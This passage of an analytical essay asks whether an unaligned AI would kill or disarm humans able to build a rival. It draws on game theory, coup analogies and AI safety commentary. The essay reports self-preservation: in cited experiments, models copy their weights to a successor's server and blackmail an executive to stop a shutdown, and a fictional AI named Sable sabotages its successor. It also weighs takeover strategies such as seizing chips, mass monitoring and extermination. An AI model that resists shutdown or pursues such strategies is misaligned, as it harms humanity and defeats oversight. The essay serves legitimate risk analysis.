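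Skill is the other part of the capacity to build a rival, and AI is changing how much of it has to come from people. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

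The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI assistance Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, or at 60 percent of its present pace. This rough calculation suggests that skilled people with enough chips could still build advanced AI without it, only more slowly.

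Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also credits AI with some of its recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of AI.

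That description still involves scientists, but it leaves open how much skill they need. A scientist working with an AI might design an experiment or merely choose between two the AI suggested. An unaligned AI would have much more reason to worry about the scientist who designed the experiment.

If AI takes over more of the research, the capacity to build a rival will depend less on what people know and more on what they control. The equivalent among a dictator's allies would be a shift from ability to position. Someone with a large data centre and a copy of a capable model might be able to start building a rival without understanding how it worked, while a brilliant researcher without either could do little. The strict criterion would then cover fewer researchers but would include owners and officials with no technical training. This shift could happen quickly, since Mowshowitz (2026), in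 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

People who rely on AI for their research may also be less of a threat to that AI. If a company used the first superintelligence to develop its next model, it would be asking that AI to build a rival, and the AI could refuse or cheat. In the passages that AI in Context quotes, Sable does something like this when its makers try to produce a smaller model from it. Sable breaks into their systems and replaces the new model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with ones it prefers. Humans who depended on AI for research would then need a second AI that the first did not control, or need to go back to doing the work themselves.

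### Whether survivors could rebuild the capacity

The argument covers farmers and infants only if it also assumes that, even if the AI removed everyone who could build a rival now, the survivors could eventually recover the knowledge and equipment to build one. This assumption matters most if the AI has the goal MIRI describes, which is never having to worry about rivals again.

Survivors could probably rebuild, given enough time. They would know that superintelligence was possible, and they might have books to learn from. But they would need mines, power stations, chip factories and people who could run them. It took about eighty years to get from the first electronic computers to the AI of 2026, with a large and growing world economy. Survivors could copy earlier work, but they would be fewer and poorer.

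Suppose the survivors took fifty years to build a superintelligence. At ten thousand times human speed, the first AI would have done 500,000 years of thinking by then. Even if the need for experiments slowed its technological progress a thousandfold, it would still be five hundred years further ahead. So the survivors might well succeed, but their superintelligence would be much less likely to threaten the first one than a rival that an existing company finished next year.

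In another example with invented numbers, today's AI companies have a 20 percent chance of building a rival if the AI leaves them alone, and that rival would have a 5 percent chance of winning, so the companies pose a 1 percent risk to the AI. If the AI stopped the companies, the survivors would have a 50 percent chance of eventually building a rival, but that rival would have only a 0.01 percent chance of winning. The survivors would therefore pose a 0.005 percent risk, which is 200 times smaller.

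Whether the AI would act against the survivors then depends on how much it would have to give up to do so. If that were 0.1 percent of what it stood to lose, it should stop the companies and leave everyone else alone. If it were only 0.001 percent, it should act against everyone. The farmers would then be in danger because removing them would take so little, and their capacity to build a rival would have very little to do with it. An AI that acted against everyone for this reason would no longer be singling out the people most able to challenge it, the tallest ears of grain.

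Human rulers have sometimes acted against more than the people who could challenge them at the time. The oligarchs of Corinth tried to kill an infant, but an oracle had pointed to that one child. Roessler found African rulers pushing out whole ethnic groups along with their former allies, but the rulers feared these groups because they already had members in the army and the government. Neither case is much like acting against people whose descendants might one day rebuild an entire industry.

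The AI would also have much longer to respond than a ruler does. Musharraf's supporters overthrew Sharif within a day, whereas survivors would need decades to rebuild the industry behind advanced AI and would find it hard to hide the factories and power stations. The AI might therefore not need to kill them.

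## Would the AI need to kill, or only to disarm?

An AI that judged humans by whether they could build a rival would still have to decide what to do about those who could. Rulers face the same choice. The Athenians ostracized powerful citizens instead of killing them, and a dictator can make many generals harmless by giving their regiments to someone else. An AI might take away the equipment a rival would need, watch people closely, or kill them.

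The AI loses something with each response and still faces some risk. In the last section's example, today's AI companies posed a 1 percent risk to the AI, and the people left after it had stopped those companies posed a 0.005 percent risk. Suppose the AI would lose 0.01 percent of what it had at stake by seizing every advanced chip and chip factory, and another 0.001 percent by monitoring everybody afterwards, which would stop 99 attempts in 100.

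| Response | Cost | Risk that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | None | 1% | 1% |
| Seize the chips and factories | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| Seize them and monitor everybody | 0.011% | 0.00005% | About 0.011% |
| Kill everybody | Unknown | None | Unknown |

Seizing the equipment removes nearly all of the danger. Killing everybody would be better for the AI only if it lost less than about 0.011 percent by doing so, counting any work people could have done for it and any damage they did while resisting.

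### Killing or monitoring

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says killing people sounds much easier for an AI than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt at a competing superintelligence, while they do their best to subvert the monitoring. He also thinks it would be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever people built next.

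He compares killing people, which the AI would do once, with keeping them disarmed, which never ends. If people made one serious attempt a year and the monitoring missed one in 10,000, the chance that at least one attempt got through in a thousand years would be about 10 percent. But a late attempt would produce a rival that was centuries behind, so the AI could tolerate missing a few.

A commenter on the post replies that monitoring would also take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and the energy they used would not be large compared with what the human's own body uses. The same systems could run the places where people lived. The AI would already have similar machines everywhere else, so it would only need to make more copies.

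Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this point in his own comment. He estimated that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano concluded that even a tiny preference about whether humans lived or died would matter more than the resources saved.

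Soares and Christiano could both be right about the resources involved. Killing people might take fewer resources than monitoring them, though either would take a trivial share of what a powerful AI had. An AI that was completely indifferent to people would then kill them to save a trillionth of its resources, but the slightest wish to keep them alive would be enough to stop it.

Soares replied that his post was only about the indifferent AI. He believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with an altered version, which he doesn't count as human survival. He compares this to people preserving a wilderness but changing it to end the suffering of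 wild animals.

In this dispute, the threat of a rival matters less for a very powerful AI, because its preferences would decide the outcome even if the threat were real. But Christiano accepts that a weaker AI might struggle to make sure humans were no threat unless it killed them.

### Taking the chips

Monitoring would be easier if the AI had already removed the equipment, because it could then watch for new chip factories, which are hard to hide, instead of tracking everything everyone did.

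In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest deterring an AI with a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They expect the loss of production to harm AIs severely but set people back only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

If so, an AI could also take the advanced chips and leave people with their food, electricity and ordinary computers. It would probably want the chips for itself, so what it gained might even make up for the effort of disarming people. Similarly, a ruler who takes over a general's regiments gains an army that he would lose if he executed the general and disbanded the troops.

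An AI that tried only to disarm people would have to deal with their response once the seizure began. Salib and Goldstein argue that both humans and AIs have reason to make any attack permanent, because an opponent who survives with some power may regroup and strike back. If an AI killed only the chief executive who was trying to shut it down, a much broader coalition would come after it. An AI that seized half the world's data centres would face the same problem, much as Sharif did after he dismissed Musharraf.

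Disarming people permanently does not require killing them. A conquered country without an army may be unable to fight back for generations, even though its people are alive. An AI strong enough to take all the equipment people could use to resist it at once could probably stop there. An AI would have the strongest reason to kill for its own safety if it could start such an attack but could not be sure of finishing it.

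### When other AIs are the serious rivals

As the last section explained, an AI might have more to fear from other AIs, including its own successors, than from humans. This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI would single people out for their capacity to challenge it, but even if the objection is right, people would not be much safer.

Christiano thinks a conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A society as a whole gains very little by developing a few days faster, but in a war that speed may win one side a much larger share of everything. An AI fighting an equal might therefore take resources that people needed, or wreck their environment, which it would not have bothered to do in peacetime.

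An AI might also target people for what they could add to the other side. If it were at war, it would have reason to destroy a data centre that its enemy could capture, even if the owners had no plans to help anyone. The AI would still be judging by capacity, but the capacity would lie in the equipment, so the owners would be safer if they gave it up.

Commenters on Soares's post disagree about how several AIs would treat humans. One expects the AIs to cooperate in taking power from people, as colonial powers did even while fighting one another. Another doubts that AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans, and points out that humans could trade with them too. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

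If he is right about that, the winner might soon have little to fear from anyone. In the model of rulers and deputies, a very able ruler could safely employ a brilliant deputy who would have overthrown a weaker one. A far superior AI might likewise ignore a human who could build a rival, since it could deal with the rival.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the able ruler keeps a deputy who makes him richer, while an AI might not need people at all. If it didn't fear them either, it would have no reason to kill them for its own safety, but also no practical reason to protect them. Their survival would then depend on the side effects of its actions, such as climate damage from rapid industrialization. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year, but an indifferent AI would not accept even a delay that short.

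### An AI that still needs people

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three groups by power. Humans can reliably control the weakest, and the strongest could reliably overpower humanity. The wide range of roughly human-level systems in between might win or lose a fight. An AI in this range would use up resources fighting and lose the work of the people it killed.

That work might be useful even if the AI could do every job better than a human. Salib and Goldstein explain why with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. The accountant is slower but gives up less by doing the job, which economists call a comparative advantage.

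An AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might run short of computing power. Any computing power it used to guide robots around a server room would be unavailable for finding primes. The AI might do better to have people maintain its servers in exchange for something it could produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people can live without. People can live without advanced AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power production and let people starve.

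Soares objects more generally that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with humans once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. Comparative advantage shows that the AI could gain by trading with people who already exist, but not that keeping them is the best use of the land and materials they depend on.

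The people an AI needed most might also be the ones it had most reason to fear. A technician who maintains its servers also knows how to maintain a rival's, just as the officers who protect a dictator can remove him. The AI would therefore have good reason to keep its technicians alive but deny them access to spare chips, which they could use to run a rival.

### Humans and AIs in a game of attack

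Salib and Goldstein use a game to argue that, under present law, humans and a roughly human-level unaligned AI would probably attack each other. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, so the owner may switch it off or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's would want to prevent this. The game has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. The payoffs measure how well each side achieves its goals.

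| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

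In the game, an "attack" by humans can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while an attack by the AI can mean anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The game therefore treats disarming humans and exterminating them as the same move, so it cannot show which an AI would choose.

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. In their example, humans get 3,500 and an obedient AI gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. This arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not leave the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it.

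Reversing the roles shows what disarmament could look like. An AI with the upper hand might keep 3,500 for itself and leave humans 1,500. The AI would do better this way than by ignoring them, and humans would do better by obeying than by fighting. They would survive but lose control of their future.

### Whether trade could prevent an attack

Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a vaccine.

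In the revised game, each trade gives both sides 3, and they can trade again in the next round. An attack still brings up to 5,000, but it ends the game. Each side earns 5,001 from 1,667 rounds of trade, so if both expect to trade for longer than that, peace is worth more to them than a successful attack.

This result depends on how much they care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent a round.

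The risk of a rival reduces the expected value of future trade, just as discounting does. Suppose that after each round there is a 0.1 percent chance that people build a rival AI that defeats the first one. The first AI can then expect only 3,000 from trade, so a successful attack becomes more attractive. But if it could take away people's means of building a rival and still trade with them, it might gain more than by killing them. The gains from trade therefore give the AI a stronger reason not to exterminate people than not to disarm them.

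Trade also does not rule out a fight that neither side wants. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and mutual attack are stable outcomes of their game, and hope that legal rights would help each side expect peace. The counter-coups described earlier show how mutual suspicion between a ruler and his general can lead to such a fight.

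An AI might also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to attack without risk. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if the AI used its wealth to grow so powerful that it no longer feared humans or gained anything from them. They would limit the danger by forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also argue that an off switch need not be perfect, since even a fair chance that it would work makes an attack riskier.

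### Disarmament by agreement

People might also give up the means of building a rival as part of a deal. Goldstein (2025) considers such deals in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model of war to humans and AIs of roughly equal power. As with the ruler and the general, war would destroy part of what the two sides were fighting over, so some deal should leave both better off than war would.

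Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and an AI might fail to agree. They may judge their chances very differently, because an AI's test scores don't translate into odds of victory and nobody has fought such a war before. Humans may be overconfident if they are used to thinking of AIs as obedient tools. And an AI's abilities could grow quickly, so humans would have little reason to trust it to keep an agreement it made when it was weaker.

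Some deals would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are letting AIs improve themselves and letting humans keep an off switch. Any compromise makes one side stronger, and that side can use its new strength to demand more. The same would be true if humans surrendered their advanced chips in return for a promise of safety. They would be like the general who hands over his army to prove his loyalty, and the AI's promise would be no easier to enforce than the ruler's.

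Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited. In his example, each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each would therefore hold back if it expected the other to do the same, but not otherwise.

Human enemies have sometimes limited their fighting without discussing it, by stopping at lines that both sides could recognize. Goldstein takes this idea from Schelling, who pointed out that a coastline is a natural stopping place because an attack across water is so conspicuous. But an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a promise to spare each other's cities would protect only one side. If an AI meant to destroy only data centres, people might respond as if it had set out to kill them. An AI that expected this response might attack everyone from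 the start.

This may be the best argument for expecting an early AI to kill people even if it would be content to disarm them. It does not apply to a vastly stronger AI. Goldstein says models of war apply no more to such an AI than to humans who step on ant-hills.

### How many people might die

Estimates of the deaths from an AI takeover differ widely, even among people who think a takeover would be a disaster. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

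Another commenter gave a 50 percent chance that an unaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and a two in three chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33 percent. The commenter later lowered these estimates to perhaps a 40 percent chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent would. The commenter did not count people as killed if the AI preserved their brains and later revived them.

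Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects large fractions of humanity to die in a takeover but thinks extinction is unlikely. He calls the subject very speculative and doubts that moderate disagreements about the numbers should much affect what people do about AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of their book's online resources, they consider ways people might survive but call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

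These are personal judgements, and nobody has data on AI takeovers to check them against. They also cover deaths from every cause, so someone could expect nearly everyone to die and still think the threat of a rival would have almost nothing to do with it. In Christiano's list of causes, that threat matters mainly for weak AIs that are still fighting for control.

### Experiments with models that face replacement

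Researchers have tested how existing models behave when people plan to replace them, though they cannot test how a superintelligence would treat people who might build a rival. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models deceived people and tried to preserve themselves when this served a goal in their instructions. In one test, a model found a memo saying that developers would replace it with a model that had a different goal. In some runs, it copied what it took to be its own weights to the new model's server.

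Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers behaved in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

These results show that a model may act against people who are about to replace it, which is different from acting against people for their capacity alone. The memo and the email are evidence of a threat. The executive had both the power to shut the model down and a plan to do it. A model that blackmailed him acted like a general who launches a coup after hearing that the ruler will dismiss him. It might have left alone an equally powerful executive who had no such plan.

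Anthropic also ran a version in which the company had no plan to replace the model and the model's goals did not conflict with the company's. The blackmail almost disappeared, although people at the company could still have shut the model down at any time. This suggests that people's capacity to shut these models down was not enough on its own to lead to blackmail. It is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might have much more to gain from acting early and far less to lose if caught.

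A direct test would present a model with several employees, none of whom planned to replace it, and vary how easily each could do so. If the model worked against those most able to replace it, even when they had always supported it, it would be following Thrasybulus's advice.
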